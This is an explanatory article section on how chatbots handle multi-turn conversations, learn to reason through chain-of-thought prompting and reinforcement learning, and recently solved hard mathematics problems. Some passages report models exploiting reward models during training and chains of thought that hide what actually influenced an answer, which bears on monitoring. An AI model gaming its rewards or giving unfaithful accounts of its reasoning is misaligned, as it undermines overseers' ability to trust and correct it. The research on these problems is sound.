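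"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" summarizes the result as a fall from about 90% when models received the full instruction at once to 65% when it was split across several turns. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 92% to 71% in mathematics and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Across all models and tasks, the average loss was 39% of the original score. This is larger than the 28% relative loss in the fall from 90% to 65% because the average also includes weaker models and tasks with low scores.

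When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop in performance. Splitting a task into even two messages caused problems for both models they tested this way. Performance on a translation task did not suffer, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

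### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction to find out what kind of loss this was. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a model's best runs. They define unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which represents the gap between good and bad runs.

They illustrate the difference with ten invented instructions, each run ten times. One model solves six of the instructions every time and never solves the other four, so its average score and aptitude are both 60% and its unreliability is zero. Another model solves three instructions in six runs each, six others in seven runs each, and the last one never. Its average is also 60%, but its aptitude is 90% and its unreliability is 90 points. Users could learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, but they could never be sure of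 the second model's results.

When the researchers split the real instructions, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Most of the loss was therefore in reliability, though this partly follows from the definitions. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still gets the maximum aptitude score. If its chance of success fell from 100% to 40%, the method would normally count the whole loss as unreliability. The figures do show that models could usually still complete a split task in some runs, but users could not depend on them to do so.

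Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random, didn't solve the problem. Even with both the model and the simulated user at a temperature of zero, good and bad runs still differed by roughly 30 points. One different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

### Why models lose track

Models often answered before they had enough information. In programming and mathematics, they averaged 31% when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64% when it came in the last fifth. Some instructions may invite both early answers and mistakes, so this doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures. But the transcripts showed models building on their earlier wrong answers, which grew longer as a result. Models also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. The two reasoning models in the study,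 o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others, and their replies were a third longer, leaving more room for unsupported assumptions.

Repeating the user's messages helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the instructions were split across messages, 65% when every new message repeated all the earlier ones, and 77% when the user summed everything up at the end, compared with 93% with the original instructions. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a summary of everything they have said and use it to start a new chat. Starting again removes the model's earlier mistakes from its input.

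The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show how much better a person would have done with the same messages. People also make assumptions, but they seem to check them more often. Laban and colleagues cite research in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask follow-up questions. The simulated user was also unusual because it never gave up and always revealed everything necessary by the end. The researchers therefore think real conversations are harder, although a real user might warn the model that more details are coming. The tasks were all in English and had fairly definite answers, so it is unclear whether models lose track in the same way when they help someone write a story.

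### Results from 2026

Laban's team has since repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article says the new loss is relative to the version with all the pieces in one list, whereas the original 39% was relative to the full instruction. The original loss would have been about 36% relative to the list, so the improvement may be about three percentage points instead of six.

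Training designed for the problem has had a much larger effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to wait until it had all the information and then give the answer it would have given to the complete instruction. Its accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Four other models also improved, but the test had only about 100 instructions per task. The paper concludes that developers can largely close this gap. If so, the gap results more from training models mostly on complete requests than from a basic limit of language models.

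A model that has learned to wait might also wait too long. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) introduced a test for this in October, in which each user message has a label showing whether the model has enough information yet. The test originally had 504 conversations. In about a fifth of them, the user provided everything necessary early on, so a model could not do well just by waiting until the end. Eight people checked the conversations and found that some labels marked the information as incomplete when the only missing details were ones anyone would assume. The researchers corrected these labels and dropped 81 conversations, leaving 423.

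MultiChallenge, a test from Scale AI, covers other faults of long conversations. It measures whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction, uses details the user mentioned before, stays consistent with its own statements, and revises a text reliably through several versions (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, *MultiChallenge Update*). The 2015 film model lacked this consistency when it claimed to be a lawyer and then a doctor. Gupta and colleagues have rewritten about 54 ambiguous tasks and replaced the LLM judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agrees better with human ratings. Scores on the revised test are therefore not directly comparable with older scores, even for the same model.

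## How did chatbots learn to reason?

When Vinyals and Le asked their 2015 chatbot for ten minus two, it answered "seventy-two". In September 2024, OpenAI's model o1 solved about three quarters of the problems in a competition for the strongest US high school mathematicians. Larger pretrained models account for part of this improvement. Researchers also found that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to write steps that lead to correct answers.

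### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of showing the working as well as the answer in a prompt's examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt first explains that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

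The model then receives a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answers 27 after the standard prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

The Google researchers wrote eight such examples and tried them on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The table shows the share of problems that several models solved.

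| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Including worked steps in the prompt more than tripled the score of the largest PaLM, a Google model, but slightly lowered the scores of the small models, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Even the middle-sized PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, often misread problems. Asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy would get from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet into 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. On the easiest set of problems, which took only one step to solve, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without worked steps in the prompt.

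### Why written steps help

A Transformer passes its input through the same fixed series of layers for every new token, whether the question is easy or hard. If the first token of its reply to the apple problem has to be the answer, the network must compute 23 − 20 + 6 in a single pass. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of the input, and the next pass only has to add 6. The network can use more passes on a harder problem by writing out more steps.

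Wei and colleagues tested why writing out steps helps, using LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, which solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems without steps and 14.3% with them. When the model wrote a row of dots before answering, it scored 6.4%, which suggests that the extra computation from more tokens was not enough by itself. When it gave the answer first and the steps afterwards, it scored 6.1%, which suggests that the steps did not help just by bringing up relevant facts from its training. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, apparently because the model could not turn a whole story into one equation at once. The benefit therefore seems to come from intermediate results that the model can use to work out its answer.

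The researchers also read 50 LaMDA solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning in only one or two. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding. These problems had numerical answers, and bad reasoning leads to the right answer much more often on yes-or-no questions.

### Majority voting

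One wrong step can make a solution's final answer wrong, but separate attempts often go wrong at different steps. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) therefore had a model sample 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

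Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10% of them. Out of 40 attempts, about 16 will give the right answer and at most about 4 will agree on any wrong one. A vote that picks the most common answer will almost always be right, even though most of the attempts are wrong. But if the model makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, the vote will usually pick that mistake.

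The researchers also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probabilities. This did not help (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Voting takes 40 times as much computation as a single attempt, and it works only for answers that a program can compare. It doesn't work for essays, because no two are the same.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

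Prompting and voting leave the model's parameters unchanged. To make a model reason better on its first attempt, developers can train it on problems whose answers a program can check. As in preference training, the model writes answers and receives rewards for them, but the rewards depend on the program's check rather than on human preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

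The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in Nature. Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and showed it no examples of good reasoning. They prompted the model to think first and then answer, and to mark where each part began and ended. A program compared its answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code for programming problems on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the markers correctly, but not for the quality of its reasoning steps. The researchers avoided using a reward model here because they had found that, in long training runs, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

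For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of a right answer is (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and that of a wrong answer is (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two right attempts more probable and those of the six wrong attempts less probable.

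The same right answer counts for more when it is rare:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, none of them beats the average, so the model learns nothing from it. The same is true if all eight are right.

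To keep a single update from changing the model too much, the algorithm maximizes the average over the group of

min(ratio × advantage, limited ratio × advantage) − β × drift

Here the ratio is the new probability of an attempt divided by its old probability, and the limited ratio is the same number kept within a fixed range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a right attempt has become 1.5 times as probable, the formula uses 1.2, so raising the probability further in that update gains nothing. The last term penalizes drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, much like the penalty in preference training.

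PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses a separate network to estimate how well an attempt should do. Replacing that network with the group mean makes training simpler and requires less compute. The signal is still crude, because every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including any mistakes the model later corrected. But useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so they become more probable over millions of attempts.

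### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek published. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought but does not give the algorithm. Both companies tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each exam has 15 problems with numerical answers. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone.

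| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% of 64 attempts |
| o1-preview | 45% | 57% of 64 attempts |
| o1 | 74% | 83% of 64 attempts |
| R1-Zero before training | 16% | |
| R1-Zero after training | 78% | 87% of 16 attempts |

The last column gives the score, followed by the number of attempts included in the vote. OpenAI's announcement also gives 12% for GPT-4o elsewhere, which hardly affects the comparison. R1-Zero's rise is better evidence for the method because DeepSeek measured the same model before and after applying it, whereas OpenAI does not say how else o1 differs from GPT-4o.

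DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. During training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one solution, it used the word when it stopped in the middle of an equation and started again.

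OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with more training and with more time spent thinking about each problem. Its charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so the later gains took far more computation than the earlier ones. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a trained scoring function chose among them, its accuracy reached 93%.

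R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, the version for the public, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. Further stages added ordinary writing tasks and preference training. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model exploited them when it trained on them for longer.

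### Does the training add ability or reliability?

R1-Zero solved about one AIME problem in six before its training, so it already had some of the ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training ever teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128).

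An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one score and lower the other:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts before training than after. In their own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

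A model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. In contrast, fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's chains of thought, called distillation, did enable it to solve problems it could not solve before.

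The training is still valuable to users, since 128 attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right. But if the base model limits what further training can achieve, developers will eventually need a better base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could exceed that limit.

Several papers argue that reinforcement learning can teach models new reasoning abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training runs on programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls, in which models almost never succeeded for a long time and then improved abruptly. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains the same pattern with a theory that a model masters short problems first and gains nothing from longer ones until it can solve them with some regularity.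 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training has nothing to reinforce on problems where every attempt fails, which are the problems that require a new ability.

The most informative experiment is by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier study). Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so they built small models of 100 million parameters and pretrained them only on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning and counted a solution as right only if every step was right. On problems of the length used in pretraining, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yang Yue's team had found. For pass@128 to rise, the training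 problems had to be ones the models could solve, but only occasionally. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on these and also on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42%.

The models also needed to have seen some relevant examples before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to problems about a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1% or less. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that a model that had seen chains of two linked problems learned to solve chains of three to five, while a model that knew only the separate parts did not improve. Other researchers have found that a model can learn to combine skills without such examples, so this requirement may not always apply.

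Greater reliability on single steps can also enable a model to solve long problems, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

Other work from 2026 still finds that training mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed before training and solved afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training was in the format of the answers, while longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning. Studies of the networks'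 internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal patterns linked to reasoning that appear only during training, but *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes what a model tends to write but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable on familiar kinds of problems, but it can also add ability when the problems are just beyond what the model can already do. The clearest evidence for added ability comes from very small models and artificial problems. Outside researchers cannot test o1's base model, so they cannot tell whether reinforcement learning added ability there too.

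### Do puzzle failures show a limit of reasoning?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 8 need 255. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple found that beyond about 8 disks, the models broke the rules or repeated earlier positions, and that they wrote less on the hardest puzzles than on easier ones. Apple also found that ordinary models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles.

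A small error rate could explain part of this. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will complete the 127 moves of a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake 28% of the time, and the 255 moves of an 8-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a 7-disk attempt by a 4-billion-parameter model that was not using a long chain of thought. The model played correctly for 22 moves, then lost track of where the disks were and put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making invalid moves until move 63, when it wrote that all the disks had arrived.

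*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that Apple's test doesn't distinguish between finding a method and typing out every move. The critics asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and nearly all the programs were right. The critics call their test preliminary. An obvious weakness is that the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

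Apple's researchers replied that chance errors in choosing tokens were not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to zero at 8 disks without random sampling. With sampling, it was 18.2% at 8 disks and zero at 9. This rules out random sampling as the main explanation, but a model can make mistakes without it. Their better argument is that models also failed at river-crossing puzzles with only 11 moves, too few for small errors to add up to much. The critics explain this by arguing that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but almost no thought at each one, while shorter puzzles can require a search among alternatives.

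The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. The models could usually state the method for the Tower of Hanoi, but they could not carry it out for hundreds of moves without running code, and they had trouble with some short puzzles that required planning. These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact number of disks they could handle doesn't tell us what the systems of late 2026 can do. Failing to write out a long list of moves was never good evidence that a model couldn't reason. Nor does a correct program show that the model can reliably work through the steps itself.

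### Does the chain of thought report what the model computed?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it records how the model actually reached its answer. The network's internal calculations are hard to interpret, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour instead. For instance, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving an equally good argument each time. It would then be defending an answer it had settled on for some other reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses pairs of questions like these and finds that reasoning models do better than others but are "still not entirely faithful".

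Another approach is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. In the apple problem, a researcher could change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 4" and let the model continue. If it then answers 10, it was using the written step, but if it still answers 9, it got the answer some other way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made changes like this and found that models relied heavily on the chain in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger models were less faithful. One plausible reason is that a larger model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so its answer doesn't depend on the steps it writes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists related checks, such as asking for the answer before the reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens.

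Researchers can also plant a hint in the question, such as a remark favouring one option, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models mentioned such hints much more reliably than models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found signs that reward models make chains of thought less faithful, perhaps because people prefer answers that leave out the hint's influence. But a model that mentions a planted hint may still leave out other influences, and the tasks were artificial.

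Checkable rewards depend on the final answer, so a chain of thought has to help the model reach that answer but doesn't have to be honest. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers made the reasoning in their small models sounder, but this is possible only where a program can check the steps. OpenAI decided not to train o1's chain of thought to please users or follow company policies, so that it could monitor the chain for signs of manipulation, and it shows users only a summary. DeepSeek did train R1's chain directly, rewarding it for keeping to one language and penalizing harmful content.

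By 2026, researchers had largely stopped treating faithfulness as something a model either has or lacks. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), it depends on the model, the task and the structure of the chain, and the hidden draft may be more faithful than the explanation users see. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what influenced the model. A chain can be free of false statements and still omit the fact that decided the answer. A long chain on a hard problem is probably informative, because the model needs it to get the answer. The written steps are much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer when it could have answered at once.

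## How hard are the problems they can now solve?

OpenAI's o1 solved about three quarters of the problems on a high school mathematics exam in 2024, but each answer was a single number that a program could mark. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, requires written proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models had reached the contest's gold-medal standard. During 2026, models answered nearly all the questions in one of the hardest tests that mathematicians had written for them, and they produced proofs of several famous conjectures. Outside experts are still checking many of these proofs. There is much less evidence that a model can carry out a research project by itself.

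### The 2025 olympiad

The contest has six problems, each worth seven points, spread over two days. OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students, according to an announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that Willison reprints. It had two sessions of four and a half hours each, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

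Problem 1 gives an idea of the difficulty. The points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, form a triangle with n points along each side. Exactly n straight lines must together pass through all of these points, and a line is called "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. For n of 3 or more, what are the possible numbers of sunny lines?

The answer is zero, one or three. When n is 3, there are six points, and three sunny lines can cover them in pairs: (1, 1) with (2, 2), (1, 2) with (3, 1), and (1, 3) with (2, 1). For larger triangles, the proof starts by counting the points on the edge, of which there are 3n − 3. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few once n is 4 or more. At least one line must therefore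 run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it and the points on it leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, which a contestant can check by hand. The proof needs only school mathematics, but the contestant has to think of counting the edge points.

Both models failed on Problem 6, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any sizes, that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the squares on a diagonal uncovered and filling each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles. The answer is 2,112, so a contestant has to find a much better arrangement and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. The five students with perfect scores solved it.

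IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria they used for students. OpenAI instead asked three former medallists to grade its model's proofs independently, and Wei said that they agreed on every score. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports an objection from Thang Luong, a Google DeepMind researcher, that nobody could verify the medal claim because the graders did not use the official guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection has some merit because the model's reported score was exactly the gold threshold of 35, and losing one point would have reduced the result to silver. OpenAI did post the proofs online.

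Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, and its earlier systems needed the problems written in a formal language, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad*. In 2025 Gemini read and answered them in ordinary language within the time limit. Google also commissioned an outside evaluation of the public version of Deep Think. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes the model as a helpful research assistant that showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations.

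### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

A well-prepared teenager can solve an olympiad problem in a few hours. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Epoch doesn't publish these problems, so that models can't learn the answers in training. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, but a model could reach that answer by finding a pattern it cannot prove.

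When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on its 50 problems. The best score rose to 48% by May 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, solving all but one. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, so faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

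Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, one of which asks how many pairs of tendons are supported by a small paired bone in a hummingbird's tail. That question is hard mainly because few people know the anatomy, so the exam measures knowledge as well as reasoning. The best models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025. That November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

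### Problems that nobody had solved

Somebody already knew the answers to all of these test questions. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 42 of the 43 problems in Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68 on a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts.

The score is low partly because the set consists of open problems, which no person or model had yet solved. Still, a user who gave Astra one of these problems and the same budget would have had about a 3% chance of getting a solution.

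In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine mathematicians verified the proof, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had previously documented mathematical errors by OpenAI. The exact rate of growth is still unknown.

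On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of solved problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a meeting in London later that month complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people can hardly follow. Experts have closely examined some of the companies' most famous results, but those checks don't show what share of the 722 manuscripts is correct.

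### The Navier–Stokes equations

The same unreleased model had produced OpenAI's best-known result a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume, and in convenient units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The term (u · ∇)u represents the way a flow carries itself along, and Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the flow out. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can.

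The prize problem requires a smooth force, as Quanta Magazine explains, so the difficulty is finding a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the force stays smooth. Without that requirement, blowup would be easy to produce. A mathematician could choose a velocity that grows without limit, insert it into the left side of the first equation and call the result the force, but that force would normally become infinite as well.

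Two mathematicians at Fudan University, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, describe how OpenAI's proof achieves this. It starts with a vortex that collapses towards a point. If the blowup happens at time 1, the highest speed at a time t shortly before is at least

c × (1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a hundredth, this lower limit grows about tenfold.

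The vortex satisfies the equations only approximately, leaving an error that also becomes infinite. The proof cancels this error by adding small, rapid waves called pulses. Differences in speed within the vortex amplify each pulse, then viscosity damps it, so the pulse stays confined to a small region and a short time. Its motion goes back and forth, but on average it carries momentum towards or away from the axis of the vortex. With the right directions and strengths, this average transport cancels the error. The pulses create smaller errors, which the proof reduces through further rounds of correction. The final remainder is a force that stays smooth even at blowup.

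The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's official statement gives four ways to win, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Two require a proof that smooth flows last forever. The other two require a proof that they break down and allow an outside force, so OpenAI's result fits the official wording. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the problem mean the versions without a force, which the proof does not address. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

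About 10,000 agents, each a copy of a model working on part of the task, produced the proof in 88 hours. They wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that this would have cost a customer roughly $22 million at retail prices. A result from such a large effort is a poor guide to what a user could expect from one chat.

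### What a computer check establishes

A second model spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they intended. The proof in the code may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example of this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded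 that the original argument was sound.

The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step puts an upper bound on the size of a function's derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of another function. The bound in the paper uses that second function's derivatives up to order m + 4, but the bound in the Lean code uses them up to order m + 5, which is a weaker result, and is proved by a different calculation. In another step, on the effect of pressure, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

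In September, outside mathematicians had only begun to read the 166-page paper, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he thought nobody had fully verified it (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). By November, Lei and Ren had rewritten the argument in two papers for human readers, simplifying some steps and claiming no original contribution. Their work is good evidence that experts can follow the written proof, though others will need to check their version too. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. Its rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

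Other results are at different stages:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Latest news of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, on turning a thin needle in as little space as possible, holds in every dimension | 26 October | OpenAI has published the proof and a Lean version for experts to examine |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms, is false | 26 October | Three computer scientists are to lead a review |
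| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November |
| The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, is true | 20 November | Two Lean organizations certified the proof on 21 November |
| Navier–Stokes blowup can happen without an outside force | 20 November | Nobody can check it fully until the researchers release a missing data file |

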